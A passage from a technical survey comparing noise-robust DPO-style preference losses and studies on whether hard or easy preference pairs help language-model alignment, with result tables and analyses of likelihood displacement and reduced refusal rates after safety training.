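−(1 + γ) σ(m)^γ + γ σ(m)^(1+γ),

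with γ = 2 by default. The gradient weight is then 6σ(m)²σ(−m)².

| Method | m = 2 | m = 0 | m = −2 | m = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| cDPO (ε = 0.2) | −0.08 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| rDPO (ε = 0.2) | 0.45 | 0.83 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| ROPO's loss | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Dr. DPO (β′ = 1, up to a common factor) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Hölder-DPO (γ = 2) | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.002 |

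Fujisawa and colleagues prove that under Hölder-DPO, the influence of a flipped label falls to zero as the model's disagreement with it grows. Under Dr. DPO, a single pair's weight also returns to zero, though more slowly, because the formula they give makes it proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′)σ(−m). They nevertheless list Dr. DPO as bounded but not redescending. At γ = 2, Hölder-DPO's weight is the same at m and −m, so it is a symmetric loss and the two-line proof covers it too.

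Hölder-DPO's theory also assumes that a correct model would give flipped labels almost no probability. This is reasonable for labeling mistakes on clear-cut pairs, but not on near-ties. If the true reward gap is 0.5, even a correct model gives the flipped label a probability of 38%.

### Methods that can reverse a label

RW-DPO, the method of Luo and colleagues, models a recorded label in the same way as FA-DPO. FA-DPO predicts flips from a pair's features, whereas RW-DPO gives each pair its own reliability w, the probability that its label was not flipped. At w = 1 the pair trains as in DPO, at w = ½ it has no effect, and at w = 0 it trains as if its label were switched. Training alternates between updating the model and recomputing each w from the current margins. A penalty discourages lowering w, so w stays at exactly 1 when a pair's margin supports the recorded label or contradicts it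 only mildly. The penalty levels off, so w can fall to 0 when the margin strongly contradicts the label. Luo and colleagues divide the margins by their typical spread before judging what counts as mild. Without this step, the growth of margins during training would lower w for more and more pairs.

Cho, Ahn and Yun designed PLC-DPO to sort pairs into clean, flipped and tied. It uses each pair's standardized margin to estimate the probability of each state, then weights the three corresponding losses by those probabilities instead of choosing one. The model therefore trains partly on the reversed label of every pair.

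RW-DPO reverses preference pairs only under some settings. In Luo and colleagues' language-model experiment, w could not fall below about 0.54, so the method nearly ignored the most contradicted pairs and reversed none. They chose these settings because a language model's margins are a poor guide to which labels are wrong. Their consistency proofs don't cover these settings.

### Results with random flips

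Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings. They flipped up to 30% of the labels at random and gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. They used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to compare each method's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO model trained on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means a method did as well as that DPO model.

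| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

These are win rates after two passes through the data, averaged over three runs. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO seem unaffected by the flips, and cDPO does worse than no correction.

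*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) tested several of the same methods on a larger model, Llama-2-7B. The datasets were HH-RLHF and TL;DR, which contains human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-5.1 compared each method's answers with DPO's on 800 prompts and could declare a tie. The table gives wins minus losses as a percentage of all comparisons.

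| Method | TL;DR, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% | HH, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | −42 | −29 | −13 | −34 | −23 | −11 |
| cDPO | −22 | −24 | −15 | −21 | −21 | −9 |
| rDPO | +33 | +41 | +41 | +25 | +33 | +22 |
| Dr. DPO | +44 | +52 | +37 | +40 | +44 | +24 |
| DPO with each pair weighted by σ(m) | +44 | +53 | +37 | +45 | +49 | +20 |
| PACMR-DPO | +48 | +53 | +50 | +45 | +61 | +24 |

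PACMR-DPO is Qu and colleagues' method. It learns a weighting function by checking whether the model's preference stays the same after a program translates the prompt into Chinese and back. The row above it shows their simpler comparison, which multiplies DPO's weight by σ(m). The result, σ(m)σ(−m), is the weight of the sigmoid loss, so this row should be close to Dr. DPO, and it is. On most of these tests, a one-line change to the loss gave most of PACMR-DPO's improvement.

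In their largest experiment, Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in OASST1, a set of multilingual conversations. They used GPT-4 to judge whether a model's answer was better than the response people had preferred in the original data.

| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| rDPO | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1 | 64.7 |

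Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B for one pass on 20,000 preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with reference responses. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss won 60.7% of comparisons, ROPO's loss 58.4%, DPO 55.5%, rDPO 55.2% and cDPO 54.4%. With no added flips, the sigmoid loss already led DPO, 63.3% to 60.3%. On HH-RLHF, it led DPO by 1.3 points with no added flips and by 2.5 points with 40% flipped.

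In these tests, cDPO never clearly beats DPO, which fits the double shrinkage of its margins. rDPO's results are inconsistent. It wins easily in Qu and colleagues' tests, gains about five points in Luo and colleagues', and gains nothing in the other two. Losses that reduce the weight of contradicted pairs beat DPO wherever the flips are random. Their lead varies widely, partly because of how the tests are scored. A small but consistent improvement can produce a large lead when methods are compared head-to-head with DPO, but not when each is compared with a fixed reference.

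### What the gains measure

Catching flipped labels seems to explain only part of these gains. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, after one pass with no labels flipped, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO already had win rates of about 49% against the same reference, compared with 38% for DPO. DPO gained another 12 points from its second pass, so its training was far from finished after the first. Flipped labels also hurt the two robust methods after one pass, with both falling to about 32% as the flips rose from zero to 30%. And PLC-DPO did as well as RW-DPO, even though its corrections landed on flipped pairs no more often than chance and RW-DPO's were more accurately targeted.

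A likely explanation is that the robust methods move the model farther in the same number of steps. Randomly flipped labels keep DPO's margins small, which means the model has changed little from its starting point. The robust methods give less weight to the pairs that would shrink the margins, so the margins can grow.

Luo and colleagues' simulations with linear models support this. When labels were flipped at random, the robust methods cut the error in the estimated rewards, relative to the size of the true rewards, from 0.63 under DPO to about 0.4. Nearly all of that improvement came from estimating the rewards' size more accurately. The angle between the estimated and true directions, which determines how the model ranks responses, was about 22 degrees for DPO and between 21 and 22 degrees for every robust method, compared with 9 degrees when the labels were correct.

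If the problem is mainly size, a lower β or longer training might give DPO much of the benefit of a noise-robust loss. The tests mostly don't settle this, because they use one β for all methods. Nishimori and colleagues, for example, set β to 0.1 throughout, although Tang and colleagues had found that the best β can differ tenfold between losses.

There is better evidence that robust losses improve rankings when a model trains long enough to memorize its training labels. Nishimori and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits in which the larger digit tends to win, and trained a small network on them for 100 passes. With 20% of the labels flipped, the network ranked 74% of new pairs correctly using the logistic loss and 86% using the sigmoid loss. With 40% flipped, it ranked 58% and 69% correctly. Language-model developers rarely make close to 100 passes over their preference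 data, so they should expect smaller gains.

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) tests the same model on the same benchmark with and without flipped labels. Its method, GAPO (Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization), nudges the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces a batch's average margin, then gives less weight to pairs whose margins fall sharply. The paper trains Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with GAPO and with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with a fixed set and corrects for length, GAPO scored 35.7% and SimPO 32.1%. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, GAPO scored 27.8%, Dr. DPO 27.4% and SimPO 25.1%. GAPO still scored highest, but it lost about eight points to the flips and SimPO lost seven, so a higher score on noisy data doesn't by itself mean that a method is less sensitive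 to noise.

### When errors follow the content

The label flips so far were all random, and random errors have the least effect on what a model learns. Cho, Kim and Kim also flipped labels according to length, so that the data increasingly favored the shorter response. They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and measured how often it ranked test pairs correctly.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
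|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

With random flips, Dr. DPO beats DPO at every rate. With length-based flips, it is well ahead at 10%, but at 20% it falls below DPO and does worse than guessing. DPO's scores are erratic (it does better at 20% than at 10%), so differences of two or three points mean little. Dr. DPO's fall of 21 points is too large to dismiss.

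Dr. DPO's weighting may explain this. Suppose the longer response was originally better in half of the pairs. If 20% of all labels are flipped, all from the longer response to the shorter one, the labels favor the shorter response in 70% of pairs. A model that learns "shorter is better" will contradict the other 30% of labels, all of which are correct. Dr. DPO gives less weight to these pairs, while DPO keeps pushing the model to fit them. As with Tukey's biweight, a wrong estimate causes the method to discount the data that would correct it.

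GAPO does better, perhaps because its weight doesn't depend directly on whether the model agrees with the label. But at 40% it only ties DPO. FA-DPO wouldn't solve the problem either, since it can't represent a bias toward one length.

Luo and colleagues' simulations support the same conclusion. They made the label flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference, and this time the errors changed the direction that the models learned. None of the methods recovered the true direction. With 20% of labels flipped, DPO was off by 24 degrees and RW-DPO, the best of the robust methods on average, by 22. At 40%, both were off by about 58 degrees, compared with 9 for a model trained on correct labels.

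If annotators share a bias, developers should therefore not expect a robust loss to remove it, and a strongly redescending loss may make it worse. Safety labels may well have such a bias, for example when annotators judge refusals by how helpful they are, and the tests could easily miss the resulting harm. On HH-RLHF, Nishimori and colleagues asked their judge only which response was more helpful, so a model that complied with a dangerous request could score higher than one that refused.

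### The price when labels are clean

Discounting contradicted labels should hurt performance when the labels are right. In Luo and colleagues' simulations without flips, DPO's relative error was 0.16, compared with 0.18 for RW-DPO, which leaves most pairs alone. The error was 0.25 for PLC-DPO and 0.45 for rDPO, which was correcting for nonexistent noise. On the handwritten digits with unflipped labels, the unhinged loss reached only 78% accuracy, compared with 90% for the logistic loss, although the sigmoid loss reached 91%.

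The language-model tests show hardly any such drop in performance, and robust losses often win even with no added flips. But data with no added flips can still contain errors. If 15% of a dataset's labels are already reversed, a test with no added flips measures performance at 15% noise, and flipping a random 20% of all labels brings the total to 29%, because some flips repair old errors. rDPO then corrects for 20% when it should correct for 29%. The robust losses may win with no added flips because they discount the errors already in the data, so these tests don't show how much a robust loss would hurt performance when labels have been carefully checked.

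Fujisawa and colleagues trained Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on HH-RLHF with Hölder-DPO, used it to flag suspect pairs, and removed them. Every method they tried produced better answers when trained on the cleaned data, as judged by GPT-4. Plain DPO on the cleaned data also beat Hölder-DPO on the full data. Their explanation is that simpler losses can align the model more effectively once the bad labels are gone.

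This is a reason to use a robust loss to find suspect labels and an ordinary loss for the final training. However, removing the suspect labels also removes some correct ones. If those concerned rare, dangerous requests, removing them could do harm that would barely change an average win rate over ordinary prompts.

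## Do correctly labeled hard examples help?

Removing suspect labels does harm only if some of them are correct and the model would have learned from them. Several teams have tested this by training models with and without hard preference pairs, and their results conflict. Some drop the hardest half of the data and get a better model, while others do well with only the hardest tenth. The results conflict partly because the studies measure difficulty in four different ways.

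| Measure | A pair is hard if | Do mislabeled pairs look hard? | Do near-ties look hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | A model trained on other pairs contradicts its label or barely agrees with it | Yes, often the hardest of all | Yes |
| Gap in true reward | Its two responses are almost equally good | Only if they are also near-ties | Yes, by definition |
| Gap in implicit reward | A model already trained on preferences contradicts its label or barely agrees with it | Yes, often the hardest of all | Yes |
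| Difficulty of the prompt | The model's own answers to the prompt get low rewards | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

Most of these experiments also change which pairs the model is trained on, not how the loss weights them. Removing a pair sets its weight to zero throughout training, which is more drastic than replacing DPO with a loss that caps or reduces the weight of contradicted pairs.

### Dropping the pairs with the highest held-out loss

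Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, first checked whether some pairs are consistently harder than others. They trained four models 10 times each on different samples of data, and recorded when the margin of each of 300 test pairs rose above 0.4 and stayed there. The pairs reached that point in much the same order every time. Checking every margin after every step takes a lot of compute, so they also developed a measure that takes less. They split the data in half, trained a DPO model on each half, and calculated each pair's loss under the model that hadn't seen it, averaging over three random splits. The resulting ranking had a correlation of about 0.93 with the order in which models learn the pairs.

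Selective DPO trains only on the easiest pairs, meaning those with the lowest held-out loss. In tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it kept the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback or the easiest 60% of Argilla-7K, a smaller, cleaner dataset. All four models did better on both datasets than when trained on all of the data. Presenting the easy pairs in order of difficulty instead of shuffling them made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones.

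With UltraFeedback as training data, Selective DPO raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. These gains are large, but Gao, Li and colleagues chose the 50% share after seeing results on AlpacaEval's own prompts, which somewhat favors their method.

To test whether the discarded pairs were simply mislabeled, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of Argilla-7K and trained Mistral-7B on the result. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label noise isn't the main cause. But flipping a whole group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. Suppose 15% of a dataset's labels are reversed and all of these fall in the hardest 40%. Then 37.5% of the labels in that group are wrong. Dropping the group removes every error, while flipping it leaves 62.5% of its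 labels wrong. The test therefore rules out that most of the hard pairs' labels are reversed, but a large minority still could be. It also used only Argilla-7K, the cleaner dataset. The hard pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabeled pairs.

A second, more selective test flipped only the UltraFeedback labels that a reward model classified as wrong. This raised length-corrected win rates by less than one point. The result is better evidence that reversed labels are not the main problem, though only for reversed labels that the reward model can recognize. It is weaker evidence about near-ties, where the choice of label is nearly random.

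DPO's emphasis on errors probably contributed little to the damage, because these runs used a β of 0.01, which keeps the pairs' weights nearly equal. Even at a margin of 0.4, where a pair counts as learned, its weight has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.40.

### Changing the weight instead of the data

Liu and colleagues tested emphasis more directly by comparing DPO with FocalPO, the loss that slightly reduces DPO's weight on contradicted pairs. They used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 challenging prompts.

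| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 48.2% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FocalPO | 54.7% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 20.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B, FocalPO | 22.5% | 17.1% |

Liu and colleagues also trained a model with the original focal loss, which shifts weight toward pairs that the model ranks wrongly. It did worse than DPO, while FocalPO did better. They take this as evidence that training should concentrate on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

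However, the two changes differ greatly in size. Under DPO, a pair at m = −2 has 7.4 times the weight of one at m = 2. FocalPO lowers this ratio to 6, while the focal loss in this comparison, with γ = 1, raises it to 36. The result therefore shows that a large increase in emphasis did harm, but not that a small decrease explains FocalPO's gain, especially on Mistral-7B, where β was again 0.01. Between margins of −0.5 and 0.5, FocalPO's weight is 5 to 9% lower than DPO's, so it acts mostly like a slightly lower learning rate.

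### When the two responses are nearly equal

Held-out loss doesn't distinguish between hard pairs, near-ties and errors. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, avoid some of this confusion by assuming access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores they treat as true. They call a pair easy if the gap between its two true rewards is large. Training on easy pairs consistently beat training on hard ones, both for reward models and for language models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. The advantage was greatest for small models and persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often worked as well as training on the full dataset, or better, and used a fifth of the compute.

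Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, reach a similar conclusion from the Bradley-Terry model. They show that the loss on a sample of pairs estimates the expected loss more accurately when reward differences are large and consistent. Filtering by reward difference also improved reward models in their experiments, and the result extended to DPO.

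A simple calculation shows why near-ties teach so little. Suppose a single feature determines the reward, and training has to estimate how much that feature matters. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one pair provides, relative to the size of the quantity being estimated, is

Δ² σ(Δ) σ(−Δ),

where Δ is the true reward gap. This is 0.06 at a gap of 0.5, peaks at 0.44 at a gap of 2.4, and falls to 0.17 at a gap of 5. One label on a pair with a gap of 2.4 is therefore worth about seven on pairs with a gap of 0.5. Very easy pairs are also less useful, because their labels are almost certain in advance.

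These results concern pairs whose responses are close in quality. They don't show that a pair is useless when one response is clearly better but the model doesn't score it higher. For example, the reward models of Bai and colleagues wrongly favored a confident but false account of US elections. That pair is easy when judged by the gap in true reward, even though it was hard for the models.

### How training can lower both probabilities

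Training on pairs of similar responses can also make a model worse, even when the labels are correct. DPO trains the model to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and the gap can widen while both become less likely. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's by 15, the margin at β = 0.1 rises by 1 and the loss falls. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than either. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement."

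They reproduce it with one prompt and one-word answers. Before a language model picks its next word, it summarizes the text so far in an internal vector. The model scores each possible word by multiplying this vector with the word's own vector, and a higher score means a higher probability. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The two words have similar meanings, so most of what their vectors share cancels out, and the remaining direction may have little to do with "No".

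Suppose each word's vector is a single number on a scale from negative to affirmative, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. "No" minus "Never" is 0.5, so training pushes the internal vector in the affirmative direction. If the internal vector moves by 2, each word's score changes by twice that word's number. The starting probabilities are invented, and the example ignores changes to the words' own vectors.

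| Word | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (rejected) | −1.5 | −3 | 10% | 1.0% |
| No (chosen) | −1 | −2 | 85% | 23.5% |
| Yes | 1 | 2 | 5% | 75.5% |

In this example, training made "No" 23 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, so it succeeded by DPO's measure. But the model now usually answers "Yes". In the real experiment, Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small public model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

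For longer responses, the internal vectors at each position matter too. Let H⁺ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response, and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, as

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

The first term reflects how much lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen response's. The second reflects how much training on the chosen response raises its probability. A higher score therefore predicts more displacement. If H⁺ = (1, 0), a nearly identical H⁻ of (0.9, 0.1) gives a score of −0.1, while an unrelated H⁻ of (0, 1) gives −1. A longer rejected response tends to raise the score because it adds more vectors to H⁻. For example, H⁻ = (2, 0) gives a score of 1.

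When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores, the probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict this drop, so a model can represent two responses similarly even if they share little wording.

### When training to refuse reduces refusals

The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe prompts and tried to make them refuse more. Each model generated two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. The researchers always labeled a refusal as better than a response that complied, and used a reward model to choose when both responses refused or both complied. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training taught the models to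 prefer one refusal to another.

After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs in which both responses complied. This can happen even when every label is correct, since a label can accurately pick the better-written of two refusals.

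Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in the refusal rate and raised it above its starting level. Most low-scoring pairs had one refusal and one compliant response. Keeping up to 15% of the data also worked, but the refusal rate fell again with larger shares. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

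A bounded or redescending loss weight wouldn't reliably solve this problem, because the weight sets the size of each update and displacement comes from the update's direction. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO as well as DPO. They note that it is often harmless in ordinary training, where the probability may go to other good answers.

### Imitating the better response

If comparing two similar responses causes the harm, a developer could still train on the pair without comparing its responses. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* tests this with a method called MixDPO. It first trains with DPO on the pairs whose responses got AI ratings at least 0.5 apart, starting with the largest differences. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the other 7,387 pairs in UltraFeedback, training the model to reproduce the chosen response and ignoring the rejected one.

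In a preliminary test with 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, Llama-3-8B trained with DPO did worse as the rating differences shrank. In the full experiment, the hard pairs helped when the model was trained only to imitate them.

| Method, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
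| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |

To isolate the effect of the last stage, a separate comparison trained three models identically on the easier pairs. One then stopped, one continued with DPO on the hard pairs, and one switched to imitation on the hard pairs. Imitation gave the best length-corrected win rate. One likely reason is that a wrong label on a near-tie does almost no harm under imitation, because the model copies a response nearly as good as the other. This argument fails if both responses are bad, as in the pair where both helped a would-be burglar.

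Imitation can't always replace comparison, however. When MixDPO used imitation for all pairs with rating differences below 1.5, about half of the dataset, its length-corrected win rate fell to 3.8%, roughly what the model scored before any preference training. MixDPO also did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-8B, although it did slightly better with Mistral-7B. Selective DPO, which had greatly improved on DPO in its own tests, scored 3.3% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 19.5% for DPO. A score that low suggests poorly chosen settings, so it is weak evidence against dropping hard pairs, but it shows that the method needs careful tuning.

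### Studies that favor hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite of Selective DPO. They calculate a preference-trained model's margin on every pair, keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins, and train a different model on them. The table shows the accuracy of reward models on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known answers, and the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates of models trained with DPO.

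| Dataset | Reward model: hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs | DPO: hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Training on the hardest tenth of pairs beat training on a random tenth every time, by about one point for DPO and one to four points for reward models. Reward models trained on all pairs still had the highest total scores on three of the four datasets. Compared with training on all pairs, training on the hardest tenth made reward models better at judging safety and worse at judging reasoning on all four datasets. On Skywork, safety accuracy rose from 80% to 84%, while reasoning accuracy fell from 84% to 61%.

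The method doesn't quite match the theory behind it. Qi and colleagues argue that pairs with margins near zero are the most informative and that negative margins are undesirable because they indicate a reversed preference. Yet they rank pairs from the lowest signed margin up, so the method first selects the pairs whose labels conflict most strongly with the selecting model's preferences. If more than a tenth of the pairs in a dataset have negative margins, the method selects only pairs with negative margins.

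One of their tests suggests that the hardest of these pairs are bad training data. A reward model trained on the hardest 5% of SHP, a dataset of human preferences, reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the hardest 10%. Too little data probably doesn't explain the drop, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and training on the 6,000 hardest pairs from UltraFeedback gave 73.3%. Mislabeled pairs would explain it, since they should be concentrated among the very hardest pairs.

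Their result on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data (HH-RLHF) is harder to explain. A reward model trained on the hardest tenth reached 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for a random tenth, but Wang and colleagues had found that reward models trained on the lowest-margin tenths did worse than guessing. The two rankings must select quite different pairs. Length may be part of the reason, because an implicit reward adds up a contribution from every word, so long responses get more extreme values. On Skywork, the selected responses were about 7% longer than average, and choosing the longest tenth of pairs achieved more than a quarter of the improvement over random selection.

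*HPS* (Hard Preference Sampling; Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses another definition of hardness: a rejected response is hard if it is almost as good as the best one. The method starts with about 100 responses to each prompt, scored by a reward model. Training compares the best response with one of the others, drawn with probability proportional to e^(γ · reward), so a positive γ favors hard responses. With γ = 5, a response whose reward is 0.4 higher than another's is 7.4 times as likely to be drawn. In the experiments, though, γ rises gradually from −5 to 5, so training begins by favoring the worst responses and emphasizes the hard ones only later. The experiments therefore test moving from easy to hard responses, and don't show that emphasizing hard ones from the start would help.

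On HH-RLHF, an AI judge preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary DPO model in 59% of comparisons and preferred DPO's in 14%, with the rest tied. Twenty people rated both models' answers to 30 questions, giving this model an average of 3.93 out of 5 and DPO 3.82. But a separate reward model scored the two methods' answers almost identically. The margin improved most, from 0.35 to 2.72, which Zou and colleagues interpret as fewer harmful responses. A larger margin doesn't establish that, because it can grow while the good response becomes less likely, as happened in the refusal experiment.

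### Which gap should be large?

These results conflict less if we distinguish the actual gap in quality between two responses from the gap the model assigns them. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues observe that the two gaps often lead to opposite judgments of the same pair. They propose a score, alignment potential, that combines both gaps to measure how much the model still has to learn.

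For example, suppose a model has a margin of 0.2 on two pairs, one with a true gap of 3 and the other with a true gap of 0.3. DPO gives both a weight of 0.45, although the margin is 2.8 short of the true gap on the first pair and only 0.1 short on the second. The two pairs therefore look equally hard when selected by implicit reward alone. Selecting by true reward alone would separate them, but it would rank the first pair just as high if the model had already learned it.

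This may also explain how training on either the easiest half or the hardest tenth of pairs can beat the alternatives. Gao, Li and colleagues found that keeping too small a share of easy pairs hurt performance, because only the simplest remained. Qi and colleagues tested their own version of Selective DPO, which trained on only the easiest 10%, and it never beat training on a random 10% in length-corrected win rate. Discarding the hardest pairs can therefore help even though a model learns little from the very easiest.

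Calculating alignment potential requires a good estimate of the true gap, which in practice comes from another reward model. *Less is More* (2025) warns that these models also make mistakes. It combines margins from external reward models with the implicit margin and keeps pairs with large combined margins. It argues that this works because noisy pairs shrink what the model learns, just as random flips shrank DPO's margins. However, if all the reward models make the same mistake, they will all give low scores to the pairs that could correct it.

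### Hard prompts and stronger models

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, measure the difficulty of the prompt instead of the pair. They have a model answer each prompt ten times and call the prompt hard if a reward model gives the answers a low average score. For training, they draw five answers and pair the best with the worst. They then compare the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback's prompts with the same number of easier ones.

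| Model trained | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Hard prompts helped every model, but helped the first two less than easier prompts did. For the strongest of the three, the difference was very small. That model is no larger than Tulu, so skill seems to matter as well as size.

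Removing the hardest 30% of prompts raised Tulu's win rate from 34.4% to 36.9%, whereas removing a random 30% lowered it slightly. Xiao and colleagues also tried keeping the hard prompts and providing better answers to learn from. Choosing the best of 20 answers instead of the best of five didn't help. Taking the chosen answers from a much larger model didn't help either, and doing this for the hardest 40% of prompts reduced the win rate to 26.1%. A shortage of good answers evidently wasn't the only problem with the hard prompts.

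### Capacity, label errors or the loss?

Gao, Li and colleagues attribute the harm from hard pairs to the model's limited capacity. To test this, they trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-7K, starting with the easiest pairs, and estimated where performance peaked. The 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of the data, and the 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%. If that share kept rising by the same amount with each doubling in model size, a model with about 80 billion parameters would benefit from the whole dataset. This extrapolation is crude and relies on one small dataset, but it suggests that a rule for discarding hard pairs developed on small models shouldn't be applied unchanged to large ones.

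This explanation also fits the stronger model's results with hard prompts and Wibisono and colleagues' finding that small models gain most from easy pairs. Even among small models, the right selection depends on the model. A 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with easy pairs chosen by a 3-billion-parameter model than with those it chose itself. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* likewise argues that developers should select data for the specific model they are training.

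However, larger models may tolerate bad labels better. In Im and Li's experiments, the smallest model was the least robust to flipped labels, so a rise from 64% to 81% could reflect tolerance of label noise as well as an ability to learn subtle distinctions. Hidden label errors would also explain why hard pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback than on the cleaner dataset, and why the hardest 5% of SHP did so badly.

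The loss is a third cause, and the refusal experiment provides the clearest evidence for it. Both models were able to refuse, since they had refused most of the prompts beforehand, but training them to compare two nearly identical responses harmed them. This problem could persist in much larger models, because a more capable model will more often produce two refusals to the same unsafe prompt.

Discarding every hard pair would therefore be a mistake. Extra training is most likely to help on hard pairs that are correctly labeled and have clearly different responses, but a filter based on loss can't distinguish these from mislabeled pairs. *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) may illustrate this risk. Its method, RAPPO, filters out the hardest and most ambiguous pairs during DPO training. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, RAPPO scored 35% higher than DPO on helpfulness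 and 21% lower on harmlessness. If a higher harmlessness score means safer answers, the filter made the model more helpful but less safe, and an overall win rate could have counted that as an improvement.

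## Can training tell a hard example from a mislabeled one?

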